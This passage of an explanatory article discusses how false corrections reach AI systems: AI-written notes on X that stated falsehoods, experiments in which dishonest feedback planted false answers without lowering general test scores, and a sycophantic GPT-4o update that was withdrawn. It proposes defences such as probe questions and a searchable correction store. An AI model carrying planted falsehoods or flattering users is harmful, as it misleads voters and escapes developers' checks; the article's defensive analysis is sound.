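If a false correction gets past all of these defences, the damage depends partly on where the company puts it. Other people can read a public note, check its source and object. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI note on X that treated Donald Trump's presidency as having ended in January 2021, although he was in his second term. Human raters kept it from appearing. Another AI account, which had written false notes about the "No Kings" protests, eventually posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistake.

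When a falsehood enters a model through training, users have no note to read. A voter who gets a wrong deadline can't tell whether it came from an attack, an outdated web page or a guess. The developers may not notice either, since in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the models' scores on a general knowledge test barely changed after the dishonest feedback. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because the flattery was obvious in many kinds of conversation, but a false answer about one Arizona rule would appear only when somebody asked about that rule.

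The company could ask the model a fixed set of sensitive questions before and after each round of training and investigate any answer that changed. This would catch a false ballot deadline if the questions covered ballot deadlines, but not a falsehood on a subject they left out. A store of written corrections is easier to inspect, because staff can search every entry, see who approved it and delete it. If the store is public, election officials can search it too.
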